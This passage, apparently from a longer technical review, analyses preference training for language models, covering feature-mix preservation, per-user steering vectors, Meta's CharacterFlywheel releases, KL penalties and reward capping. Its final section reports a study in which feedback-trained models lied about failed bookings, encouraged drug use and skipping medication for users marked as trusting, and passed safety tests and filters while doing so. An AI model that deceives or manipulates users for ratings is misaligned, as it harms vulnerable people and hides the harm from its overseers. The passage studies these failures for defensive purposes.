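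| Model | Length-adjusted win rate | MT-Bench | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 7.58% | 6.34 | 901 |
| DPO on seed data | 9.93% | 6.34 | 1,409 |
| DPO on seed data with system prompts | 9.27% | 6.61 | 1,135 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 13.13% | 6.53 | 1,709 |
| SPA, four rounds | 14.23% | 6.56 | 2,412 |
| PFP, four rounds | 15.24% | 6.88 | 1,187 |

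The methods differ much more clearly in answer length than in win rate. Over the four rounds, answers grew by 71% under SPA and 21% under iterative DPO, but by only 5% under PFP. When asked what soil suits a cactus, the iterative DPO model wrote a numbered list of five considerations and a summary, while the PFP model wrote one paragraph.

PFP's lead over SPA in win rate is less certain. Over three runs each with different random seeds, PFP averaged 14.61% and SPA 13.15%. Kim and colleagues cite the low variance between runs as evidence of statistical significance, but a standard t-test on the six win rates gives a p-value of about 0.1. With prompts from a second dataset and only two rounds, the win rates were almost equal (12.51% and 12.17%), and SPA did slightly better on MT-Bench. PFP also raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 10.12% after DPO on the seed data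 to 15.05%, but that test did not include SPA or iterative DPO.

Kim and colleagues measured drift by having GPT-4o name the most prominent feature in each answer to the AlpacaEval prompts. They then computed the KL divergence between the initial DPO model's feature mix and the mix after each round. They put the initial mix first in the formula, so the divergence rises sharply if a feature almost disappears. The divergence grew over the rounds for SPA and iterative DPO but changed little for PFP.

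SPA is a fairer comparison for PFP than iterative DPO is, because it used the same KL penalty (β = 0.1). Iterative DPO used β = 0.01 in its online rounds. Under the odds formula, the same reward gap then shifts the log-odds between two responses ten times as much, which may explain some of iterative DPO's drift.

The largest differences were on Anthropic-HHH, a set of questions that each come with two ready-made answers and a human judgement of which is better. Over the rounds, PFP's accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.73 on harmlessness and from 0.63 to 0.81 on honesty, while both other methods got worse. Averaged over the whole test, PFP scored 74% and SPA 44%, which is below chance. But accuracy here measures how often the model's implied score is higher for the better answer. The collapsed models in an earlier chapter of this research could rank answers well and still write bad ones, so these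 figures are weak evidence that PFP's own answers became safer or more honest.

### How much each part contributes

Kim and colleagues also removed or altered one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Length-adjusted win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Features assigned at random | 11.58% | 6.76 |
| Classifier without the adjustment | 12.52% | 6.45 |
| One system prompt for both answers | 10.79% | 6.69 |
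| Two system prompts, constant temperature | 12.30% | 6.56 |
| Rising temperature instead of falling | 11.64% | 6.63 |
| 10,000 adjustment steps instead of 100 | 12.25% | 6.81 |
| Full method | 15.24% | 6.88 |

Every altered version had a lower win rate than both SPA and iterative DPO. The method's advantage in win rate therefore depends on getting several settings right at once, and a developer with a different model might not find them. The result for 10,000 steps is especially odd, because the extra steps should only match the target mix more closely. Kim and colleagues suggest that a closer match discards information about individual prompts. The chosen settings may also have happened to suit this benchmark.

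The short answers are more robust, averaging between 1,211 and 1,276 characters in the first four versions even when the features were random. The system prompts therefore probably affect length more than the exact mix of features does. Scores on Anthropic-HHH also stayed well above SPA's when the settings changed, averaging 62% with rising temperature and 69% with extra adjustment steps.

PFP also kept answers shorter than two direct corrections for length did. Adding a length penalty to iterative DPO's reward reduced the average from 1,709 characters to 1,689, and adding a length term to the DPO loss reduced it to 1,613. Neither raised the win rate. However, the researchers tuned these corrections only lightly, choosing each one's strength from two or three values after a single round, when differences in length were still small. One of the stronger penalties produced slightly longer answers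 than no penalty. Better tuning over all four rounds might have shortened the answers further.

### Whose mix does the method preserve?

No users took part in these experiments. The ratings in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4, although Kim and colleagues describe the seed data as human preferences. GPT-4o then inferred the reasons for the choices, wrote the system prompts and labelled the features in the finished answers. If GPT-4o's use of "engaging" differs from most people's, that difference affects both the training and the measurement of drift, so the mix can look steady when people would notice a change.

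A developer could replace the seed data with comparisons from the product's own users, but their needs change too. Suppose half of the seed prompts are about coding and half about essays, and conciseness is the right feature for 80% of the coding prompts and 20% of the essay prompts. The target for conciseness is then 50%. A year later, essays make up 80% of prompts, so a perfect classifier would predict conciseness for 32% of all prompts. PFP would force the average back to 50%, and 40% of essay prompts would get an instruction to be concise instead of 20%. Setting a separate target for each type of task would avoid this error.

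Keeping the mix of features fixed would not help when users' tastes change within a task. If people come to want more caveats after acting on overconfident advice, a fixed mix would prevent the model from adapting. The developer can re-estimate the target mix from a new random sample of users every few months, or set only a minimum share for each feature, which protects rare features and lets the shares of the others change.

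It makes more sense to require accuracy and safety in every answer and to set target shares only for matters of taste. PFP chooses one feature from each group, and accuracy is in the same group as safety, sensitivity, morality and trustworthiness. As a result, the system prompt stresses accuracy for only about 36% of prompts, although users need accurate answers to all of them. A steady mix also doesn't make answers correct. When asked who Larry Page is, both the PFP model and the iterative DPO model described him as the current chief executive of Alphabet, a post he left in 2019.

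PFP's fixed list of features is another limit. It has no category for flattery or for asking the user a question, so either could become more common without changing the measured mix much. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot remove biases outside its list, and they warn against fully trusting a model just because it was trained this way. They also note the cost of using a strong model for the labels and system prompts. Each round of 5,000 prompts needs 10,000 system prompts.

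### Why variety can be worth keeping

PFP assumes that the original variety is worth preserving. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a formal argument for variety when a developer does not know in advance what each user will want. Suppose an answer z has a score q_k(z) between 0 and 1 on each of several criteria, and a user gives criterion k the weight w_k, with the weights adding up to one. The answer's value to that user is

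$$r_w(z) = \sum_k w_k\, q_k(z)$$

In the example below, 80% of users give brevity a weight of 0.6 and depth 0.4. The other 20% give brevity 0.2 and depth 0.8.

| Answer | Brevity | Depth | Value to the 80% | Value to the 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Long | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Suppose the developer trains on the majority's weights, starting from a model that writes both answers equally often. With β at 0.01, the best policy gives the short answer almost every time, and the average value over all users is 0.61. Choosing the answer by each user's own weights would raise the average to 0.68.

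Gans proves that this kind of loss occurs whenever β is small enough. The proof assumes that the set of possible answers is finite, and that the training weights and some other weights that users may have each give a single best answer, with the two answers being different. It also assumes that the alternative system learns the user's weights before it answers and can pick the best answer from the whole set without penalty.

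The argument depends heavily on these last assumptions, since it is hard to do better than a system that always knows what the user wants and can always find it. In practice, a developer might draw 16 answers from the model and choose the best one. If the model writes the kind of answer a user wants 1% of the time, the 16 will include one only 15% of the time. Gans accepts that training a preference into the model can be better when time or computing power allows only a few samples.

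Variety also has little value if answers aren't matched to the users who want them. With β at 0.1 in the example, the policy gives the long answer 23% of the time, but to random users, so the average value is still 0.61. PFP has the same problem, because a steady mix helps only if each prompt gets the right features, and PFP's classifiers are often wrong.

The argument for variety does not apply when everyone has the same stable objective and the reward measures it correctly. Gans shows that in this case, training on the reward cannot reduce users' welfare for any value of β. This supports treating accuracy differently from style.

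Leaving the choice to users has its own drawbacks. Gans studies this for tools that predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and cites radiologists who often overrode well-calibrated predictions with their own less accurate judgements. In the model, a user can either ignore a tool or spend attention on it, and more informative tools take more attention. A simpler tool is better if the attention it saves is worth more than the information it leaves out. If the extra information is worth 6 cents to a user but takes 10 cents' worth of attention, the user is better off without it. A chatbot that shows five versions of every answer could have the same problem, so it is usually better for the system to choose.

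A model trained with PFP may be well suited to tailoring answers to each user, because it has been trained to write with different features on request. The developer could change the system prompt for each user instead of generating many answers and discarding most of them. However, PFP itself predicts features from the user's prompt alone, so two people who ask the same question have the same chance of getting each style.

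### Fitting each user separately

*UPSHIFT* adapts the answers to each user without changing the shared model. It relies on follow-up messages such as "make it shorter" or "show the derivation". For each past conversation s, the method records the model's internal state during its first answer and again during its last answer. It averages the difference over the user's S conversations:

$$v_u = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(h_{s,\mathrm{last}} - h_{s,\mathrm{first}}\big)$$

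Suppose a user asks for missing steps in conversations about tax, chemistry and chess. Each request changes the answer in ways specific to the topic, but every request also adds steps. Averaging the changes should weaken the topic-specific parts and keep the shared one. When the user asks something new, the method adds αv_u to the model's internal state as it writes, where α sets the strength.

The researchers tested this with 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles. A language model played each user in 60 conversations with Qwen3-8B and another 60 with Qwen3-32B. On ten new topics per user, DeepSeek-V4-Pro read the user's profile and judged which answers that person would prefer. The researchers converted these judgments into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The best version of the method raised the average rating from 1364 to 1605 for Qwen3-8B and from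 1342 to 1592 for Qwen3-32B. With gaps this large, the higher-rated model would be expected to win about 80% of direct comparisons.

Much of the improvement may not be specific to each user, though. When the researchers gave five users vectors from other users, the correct vector was ahead by only 32 to 105 points, which corresponds to winning about 55% to 65% of comparisons. Answers that follow several rounds of feedback may be better in ways that most users like. The LinkedIn profiles also contained jobs and biographies but no preferences about answers, so the judge had to infer what an accountant, for example, would want, and real accountants may differ from one another more than those inferences do.

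The main advantage of this approach for the feature mix is that one user's taste does not affect anyone else's answers. A minority that likes long explanations can keep getting them even if the shared model becomes brief. But a single vector cannot represent a user who wants short answers about code and long ones about medicine. The vector is also specific to one version of the model, so a developer who retrains often may have to recompute every user's vector after each update. Many users will also never provide 60 conversations with feedback for computing a vector.

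Fitting a personal vector to each user also removes a safeguard, because users who object to flattery can no longer offset those who reward it. *UPSHIFT* warns that some users may favour sycophancy, unwarranted confidence or unsafe content, and that developers should not optimise for such preferences unconditionally. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that personalised preference learning can introduce up to 20% safety misalignment.

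A developer can reduce this risk by personalising only selected features, such as length or the use of bullet points. That is difficult with UPSHIFT because its vector captures whatever recurs in a user's feedback, which can include a taste for agreement. But setting α to zero restores the original model, so the developer can run the same accuracy and safety tests with and without a user's vector, and weaken or remove the vector if it makes the results worse.

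## Limiting how far each update moves the model

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes, so developers can keep each update small and collect new feedback before the next one. Meta's report on CharacterFlywheel, the process behind its AI characters, is the most detailed public account of this approach. It covers seven versions from before the public launch in July 2024 and eight from after it, one of which failed.

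### Meta's training cycle

Nie and colleagues compare the process to climbing a mountain whose shape they cannot see. The height is user engagement, which they can measure only by giving a version of the model to users. Between live tests, they use reward models to estimate which way is up, but those estimates are reliable only for answers similar to the ones already collected.

The team caps each character at 3% of the sample, because a few popular characters could otherwise shape how all the others talk. It also makes sure that at least 10% of the conversations are at their first turn, and adjusts the mix of languages, regions, purposes and conversation lengths.

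Some annotators judge the latest reply in a logged conversation, while others chat with a character and compare two replies at every turn. They rank replies by how engaging they are and mark needless refusals and stock replies. Meta trains two kinds of reward model on these rankings. The pointwise model scores one reply at a time and guides reinforcement learning. The pairwise model compares two replies and predicts which one annotators would choose, and Meta uses it only for evaluation.

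Reward models go out of date within weeks. One trained on data up to mid-November 2024 and tested on the batch from late December matched annotators' choices in 62% of comparisons from logged conversations and 55% of those from live chats. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. After the team added the December batch to the training data, agreement rose to 74% and 67%.

Meta starts with Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tunes it on selected replies, uses a small DPO stage for urgent fixes to safety and style, and finishes with reinforcement learning. The reference model for the KL penalty is a running average of the initial and intermediate checkpoints, so it follows the policy slowly.

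In the seven-day live tests, about 10% of traffic typically goes to the new version and 10% to the current one. "Engagement breadth" is the share of days on which a user is active, averaged over all users in the test. "Engagement depth" is the total amount of activity, such as messages sent, averaged over only the users who were active. Depth can rise just because light users leave, so it is only meaningful alongside breadth.

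### Why thumbs-up made a poor training target

Meta trained classifiers to predict several user signals, including further messages and thumbs-up. These two predictions agreed well with the annotator-based reward model about which versions were better. But Nie and colleagues found four biases, so they decided against using these predictions as rewards in reinforcement learning.

The first is delayed feedback. Users often ignore a clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows it, so the classifier favours wordy answers over questions. A policy trained on it would learn to guess instead of asking. Users also tend to react at the end of a conversation, when people say thank you and good night. Their feedback therefore rewards flattery and farewells, as in Meta's experiment with hearts.

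The other two biases come from the conversation around the reply. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier can predict reactions from the use alone. If romance gets more thumbs-up, training would encourage characters to steer ordinary chats towards it. This bias would do little harm if replies could not change the use, because every candidate reply would get the same bonus. The classifiers also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns. A user who is already delighted may approve of almost any reply, so the score is a poor measure of the latest one.

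Meta instead uses the predictions in rejection sampling. For each logged prompt, a model writes several candidate replies, which are ranked partly by predicted reactions. The best one joins the fine-tuning data if its reward-model score is high enough. This is a gentler use of a flawed signal, because rejection sampling can only select from replies that a model already writes. Choosing the best of k candidates changes the distribution of replies by a KL divergence of at most ln k − (k − 1)/k, or about 1.8 nats for 16 candidates, whereas reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit.

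### Tracking style at every stage

Meta's team keeps a changing list of stylistic features, such as a reply's length, its number of emoji, or whether it contains the phrase "I feel like". They compare how common each feature is in chosen and rejected replies, and in the candidates that rejection sampling accepts and discards. The second comparison can reveal features that rejection sampling favours even if annotators do not. They also measure these features in the policy's replies after fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning, to find the stage at which a feature increased.

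One problem was stock phrases, including "OMG" (4.1%), "LOL" (3.3%) and "mind blown" (3.2%). The team wrote a program to strip them from the fine-tuning data and reinforcement learning prompts, and repetitive phrases in live traffic fell by 60%.

The prompts matter because they contain the character's earlier replies, and language models tend to continue in the same style. In one test, the team removed all emoji from the text that the reward model scored, but the average number of emoji still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy picked up emoji use from the conversation history and amplified it. Imitation can explain why emoji appear, but it should not by itself make them more than twice as common. The reward model may still have favoured the cheerful wording that usually comes with emoji, in which case cleaning the prompts would only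 partly help.

The team also describes a surge of emoji in versions 11 and 12, followed by a correction, but the published numbers do not confirm either. In the appendix, emoji appear in 15.9% of version 11's replies and 16.7% of version 12's, lower shares than in any of the first eight versions, and there are no figures for later versions.

### The failure of version 12

Before releasing a new version, Meta calculates its win rate, which is how often a reward model rates its reply above the old version's on the same prompt. Meta tracks this separately for user traffic and internal traffic, which comes from people testing the characters for Meta. The table compares the pointwise model's win rates with the live results.

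| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
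| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic and the lowest on internal traffic. Breadth did not change, and depth fell by 2.9% (95% interval about −5.6% to −0.2%). Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the policy towards replies that the reward model could not judge reliably. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, keep win rates below 65%, and aim for 60%.

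One failure is weak evidence for a limit as precise as 65%. If one of the eight versions had failed for an unrelated reason, it would still have had a one-in-eight chance of being the version with the highest user win rate. The successes also fit the limit poorly. Version 11 went above 65% and did very well. Version 14 reached 68.1% and had the largest rise in breadth, although Meta reports that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit. Meta may have been using win rates measured by the pairwise model, which were 64.0% for version 14 and 66.8% for version 12. Another passage gives the limit as 70%, which does separate version 12 from the rest, but so would any figure between 68.1% and 70.7%.

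Across the seven versions other than version 12, higher user win rates went with larger gains in breadth (correlation 0.85). A strict ceiling of 60% might therefore have prevented some of Meta's best results.

The internal win rate looks at least as informative. The three versions that scored about 50% or less (8, 12 and 15) had no clear gain in breadth, while the five that scored above 57% all gained. But this pattern comes from the same eight versions, and not all the gains came from better conversation. Version 9 introduced image generation, which by itself raised breadth by 1.7%, and version 10 extended it.

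The cause of the failure is also uncertain. Nie and colleagues cite version 12 as a reason for not using predicted user reactions in reinforcement learning, which suggests that such predictions may have been part of its reward. If so, the reward signal may have caused the failure, rather than the size of the update.

Users can also dislike a large change in itself. MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, an account of training a role-play model for the Talkie and Xingye apps, describes long-term users rejecting new models even when they were better, because familiar characters suddenly sounded different. Some switched back to the old version. A big update can therefore do badly in a one-week test even if the reward model correctly rated it as an improvement.

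A developer can find a limit for their own product by saving several checkpoints from one training run, for example at win rates of 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%, and testing each on a random group of users. The results would show the point at which gains with live users stop matching the gains predicted by the reward model.

### Engagement was the target

These tests do not show whether Meta's users were better off. Nie and colleagues describe the product as serving entertainment, social connection and well-being, but they report no measure of users' satisfaction, loneliness or regret. The annotators' rankings are not an independent check, because the annotators also judged how engaging a reply was. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47% to 63% over the first eight versions, but this measures the characters' tone rather than the users' mood.

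Some of the other measures do reflect quality. The share of cases in which characters broke their instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, which probably helped people who wanted a particular character. General ability fell at first and then only partly recovered. On MATH, a benchmark of hard maths problems, the Llama baseline solved 68.0% of problems, version 7 solved 50.5%, and version 14 solved 58.7%.

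### How well the KL penalty works

The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, whether or not the movement is an improvement. A higher β reduces the policy's shift toward features that the reward model overrates, but it limits real improvements just as strongly.

Results differ on how much the penalty helps. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), it worked like early stopping, in that quality at a given distance from the initial model was the same whatever the penalty's strength. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried weights from 0.001 to 0.1 on an 8-billion-parameter model, and a stronger judge found similar reward hacking at all of them. But in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward-model score and increased the win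 rate according to a separate judge. The same weight can be strong in one study and weak in another because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards.

Ackermann and colleagues compared the penalty with gradient regularisation, which steers the policy away from parameters where a small change would sharply alter the reward. They argue that a reward model's errors often form narrow peaks in the reward. The first column of results shows win rates against reference answers, and the other two show accuracy on school maths problems.

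| Training | General chat (3B model) | Maths, checked by rules (0.5B model) | Maths, scored by a model (1.5B model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No brake | 44.2% | 52.1% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 44.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2% | 56.2% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty prevented a collapse when a model scored the maths answers, but it lowered accuracy when rules checked them and there was less to exploit. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found a similar drop in a controlled test, where raising β to 0.3 cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty keeps the policy close to the base model's mix of good and bad ways to earn a reward, which helps only if that mix is better than the one training would reach without the penalty.

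Gradient regularisation did best in all three tests, but it may not help with the biases that matter most in user feedback. It steers the model away from narrow peaks in the reward, and a reward model that slightly overrates warmth in every answer produces no such peak. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could even favour broad errors of this kind.

### Capping the reward and taking small steps

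A developer can also limit how much an update gains from very high scores. Fu and colleagues replace the reward-model score r of each answer with

$$r_{\mathrm{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where r_ref is the score of the reference model's answer to the same prompt. This is the Bradley-Terry probability that the reward model prefers the new answer, so its average is close to the win rate that Meta monitors. Increasing the gap from 0 to 1 point raises the reward by 0.23, while increasing it from 3 to 4 points adds only 0.03. The policy therefore has little reason to chase extreme scores.

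With Gemma2-2B, training on capped scores produced a policy that beat its starting model in 70.8% of length-adjusted comparisons, compared with 0.1% for training on uncapped scores. A different cap, which limited scores to within one standard deviation of their running average, gave a win rate of zero, perhaps because the average rises along with the policy's scores. The benefit of capping was also smaller with GRPO, the type of reinforcement learning that Meta now uses. These results support the general idea of limiting the reward, but not Meta's figure of 65%.

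Other methods limit each step directly. PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, discourages large moves away from a recent version of the policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, for unknown reasons. MiniMax stops training when the model's output becomes significantly less varied, and found that its role-play models often overfitted by the second pass through the data. But Roe and colleagues' experiments showed that a check on variety can miss a growing trait.

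Cursor updates its coding model in small steps, every few hours, and tests for regressions before each release. Jackson and colleagues report that the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.3% more often and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%. They did not compare this schedule with less frequent updates, so it is unclear whether the small steps caused these gains.

Small steps can still add up to a large change. A win rate of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1. If the same reward model judged eight successive versions and each beat the last at those odds, the odds of the eighth beating the starting point would be 1.5⁸, or about 26 to 1. That is a win rate of 96%, even though no round broke the limit. A developer should therefore also compare each new version with a much older one.

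### Adding a second reward model

Averaging several reward models can cancel out errors that only one of them makes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because the members share some errors. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from pretraining onwards than when they differed only in fine-tuning. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also says that different models can still share the errors that training exploits. A stricter approach is to use the lowest score in the ensemble. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), this reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it completely also required a small KL penalty.

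Version 12 shows how two reward models can share errors. The policy had trained against Meta's pointwise model, but on user traffic the pairwise model also preferred version 12 to its predecessor, at 66.8%. The warning came from internal traffic. Comparisons from different people and prompts are therefore probably a more useful check on over-optimisation than a second model trained on the same comparisons as the first. The developer also has to keep that check out of the training reward, or the policy can learn to exploit it too.

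### Collecting fresh prompts and comparisons

Fresh data lets the policy move further before the reward model becomes unreliable. Meta trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, the model trained on newer prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Old prompts contain replies in an old style, so they do not cover the situations the policy now creates.

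Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied training in which new comparisons arrive over four rounds. They used small models, with a larger reward model in place of human judges. In the first round, quality collapsed once the policy was about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, reward models trained on newer data prevented this collapse when each round restarted from the initial policy. Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than training on only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Averaging the scores of successive reward models added little, though it helped more when the reward models were larger.

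Fresh data did not reliably repair a policy that had already gone wrong. When each round continued from the previous policy, over-optimisation in the second round left average quality poor in the third and fourth, despite new comparisons and a new reward model. Starting each round partway between the previous policy and that policy's own starting point worked better, but did not rescue the worst runs. A developer whose latest version fails a live test should therefore return to an earlier checkpoint instead of trying to fix the fault with more training.

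## When some users reward harmful answers

A KL penalty limits how far an update moves the model on average, so it does little to prevent a large change that affects only a few users. Suppose a model discourages risky behaviour 99% of the time, and training makes it encourage that behaviour 99% of the time, but only for 2% of users. The KL divergence is 4.5 nats on those users' prompts but only 0.09 nats when averaged over all users.

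*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) found that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can produce this kind of change. The paper calls users "gameable" if a model can get positive feedback from them by harmful means, such as lying or encouraging a dangerous plan.

### Training on simulated thumbs

The experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, it generated answers for thousands of simulated users, played by a second language model that also rated the answers from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method related to DPO that learns from single answers labelled good or bad. They repeated this with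 the updated model and a new batch of users until the ratings stopped rising.

There were four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations in total.

| Setting | Situation | What users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user is tempted by something harmful, such as gambling or theft | Support for doing it | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
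| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user cannot see the error | Answers that did not mention the error | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on actions | The user is unsure about a risky step, such as skipping medication | Conversations in which they took the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers, so that more users took the risk |
| Politics | The user's question reveals their political views | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

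In the first experiments, all users were gameable. The initial model behaved well except for some of its advice on actions and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one conversation, the trained model encouraged a chef who had survived an overdose to use heroin before a critic's visit. In another, it told a transplant patient that missing one dose of medication probably wouldn't matter.

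Some of these habits spread to other settings. A model trained only on advice about actions also lied about bookings.

### How training singles out 2% of users

Treating every user as gameable makes sense for hidden booking errors, which no user can see, but less sense for therapy talk, where many people would prefer an honest answer. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy-talk experiment with a mixture of gameable and non-gameable users. Each prompt included a "memory" with notes that described gameable users as too trusting of the chatbot and the others as independent.

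Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while still behaving well with everyone else. In one example, it responded to two versions of a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife. The messages were identical, and the memories differed only in his character traits. When he was described as independent, the model praised him for facing his problem and offered to help him find its causes. When he was described as trusting, it told him that his staff and family were to blame and that he should shout more.

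A simple example shows why training leads to this. Suppose the two groups would rate two possible answers as follows:

| Answer | Gameable users (2%) | Other users (98%) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest warning | 3 | 7 |
| Encouragement | 8 | 2 |

If the model has to treat everyone alike, warning them earns an average rating of 6.92, compared with 2.12 for encouraging them. If it can tell the groups apart, it can warn the 98% and encourage the 2%, which raises the average to 7.02.

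The gain of only 0.10 points still matters because the formula for the best policy applies to each prompt separately, and the prompt includes the user's memory. When the memory describes a gameable user, encouragement scores 5 points higher, regardless of how many such users there are.

The share of gameable users does affect how quickly the model learns, because training needs enough examples from them. In *Targeted manipulation and deception emerge when optimizing*, a post about the study, the researchers argue that the number of these examples matters more than the share. When they varied the share, the model's harmfulness to gameable users stayed almost the same. A product that collects a million ratings a week would get 20,000 from gameable users if they made up 2% of the total, and still get 1,000 if they made up 0.1%.

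### What reveals a gameable user

A note describing the user as too trusting is an unusually clear cue, so the researchers also tried weaker cues. In these tests, half of the users were gameable.

In one version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target users who liked red, and it learned this faster than with the original notes. The researchers suggest that describing someone as gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful at first.

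Other versions had no memory, so the model had to rely on the conversation. It learned quickly when the opening messages of the two groups clearly differed. When the differences were subtle or the openings were identical, it needed a second message from the user and made more mistakes. About 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, but so were 20% of those with other users.

Weak cues are probably less dangerous when gameable users are rare. With the ratings in the example above, encouragement earns a higher expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. Slight evidence is enough when half of all users are gameable, but when only 2% are, the model needs a cue at least 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. The study did not test weak cues with a 2% group, so it does not show that a model could identify a small minority from a few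 ambiguous messages. A chatbot that remembers months of conversations may have much stronger evidence.

### Why averages hide the change

Suppose the model originally gives an honest warning in 95% of risky conversations, and training removes the warnings only for gameable users.

| Users | Warnings before | Warnings after |
|---|---|---|
| Gameable (2%) | 95% | 0% |
| Others (98%) | 95% | 95% |
| Everyone | 95% | 93.1% |

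A change in how the model treats 2% of users can change the overall warning rate by at most two percentage points. If the developer checks 500 risky conversations from each version, the margin of error on the difference is about three points, so the developer could easily mistake this drop for chance. But in 20 conversations with gameable users, the number of warnings would fall from about 19 to zero.

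Meanwhile, the average rating would go up. A developer who tracked warnings as a preference feature would see their share stay nearly constant, even though the model had stopped warning the people who most needed it. Keeping the overall feature mix steady, as Kim and colleagues do, would not reliably prevent this, because warnings can shift from users at risk to other users without changing the total.

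Ordinary users could see the extra goodbyes of Meta's model and the flattery of the GPT-4o update, but targeted harm is much less visible. In remarks quoted by Slashdot, Carroll said that most users would see only reasonable answers and that only the companies could detect the harmful conversations.

Standard safety tests often missed the change too. The table shows scores on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity, and lower scores are better. The first sycophancy test measures how much a model's accuracy changes when the user hints at an answer. The second measures how much the model's feedback on a piece of work depends on what the user says about the work. The toxicity score is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 completions was toxic.

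| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

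The model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original, probably because the test prompts contained no signs of a gameable user. The researchers compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. An attacker usually plants a backdoor, but this behaviour came from ordinary training on feedback.

### Safety training and filtering

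The researchers tried two defences. The first was to mix examples from public safety datasets into every round. This reduced harm only slightly, and only in some settings, even when those examples made up 75% of the training data. Yet as the table shows, the therapy model trained this way scored better than the original model on all three tests. A developer relying on those scores would have concluded that the problem was solved.

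The second defence used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced harm, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming false success, but the model instead learned to discourage people from booking. After the tool failed, the model told a user who wanted a film festival pass that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. Such discouragement is harder to detect than a lie about a booking, which the user would discover on arriving without a ticket. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll compares the problem to whack-a-mole, because the incentive remains after a filter removes one form of manipulation.

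Filtering failed in two ways. For bookings and advice, the judge often missed subtle manipulation. For therapy talk and politics, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but training on the rest still made the model harmful. The researchers' post suggests that the model extrapolated. If slightly more permissive answers consistently get better ratings, training may push the model further in that direction, even if every answer in the data is acceptable.

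Removing the worst examples may therefore not be enough, and the developer also needs to check whether the remaining ratings still favor harmful answers. On sensitive topics, a more cautious approach would be to leave users' ratings out of the reward and rely on annotators. Williams and colleagues point out that the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it cannot exploit that person's weaknesses. It can still exploit weaknesses that most annotators share.

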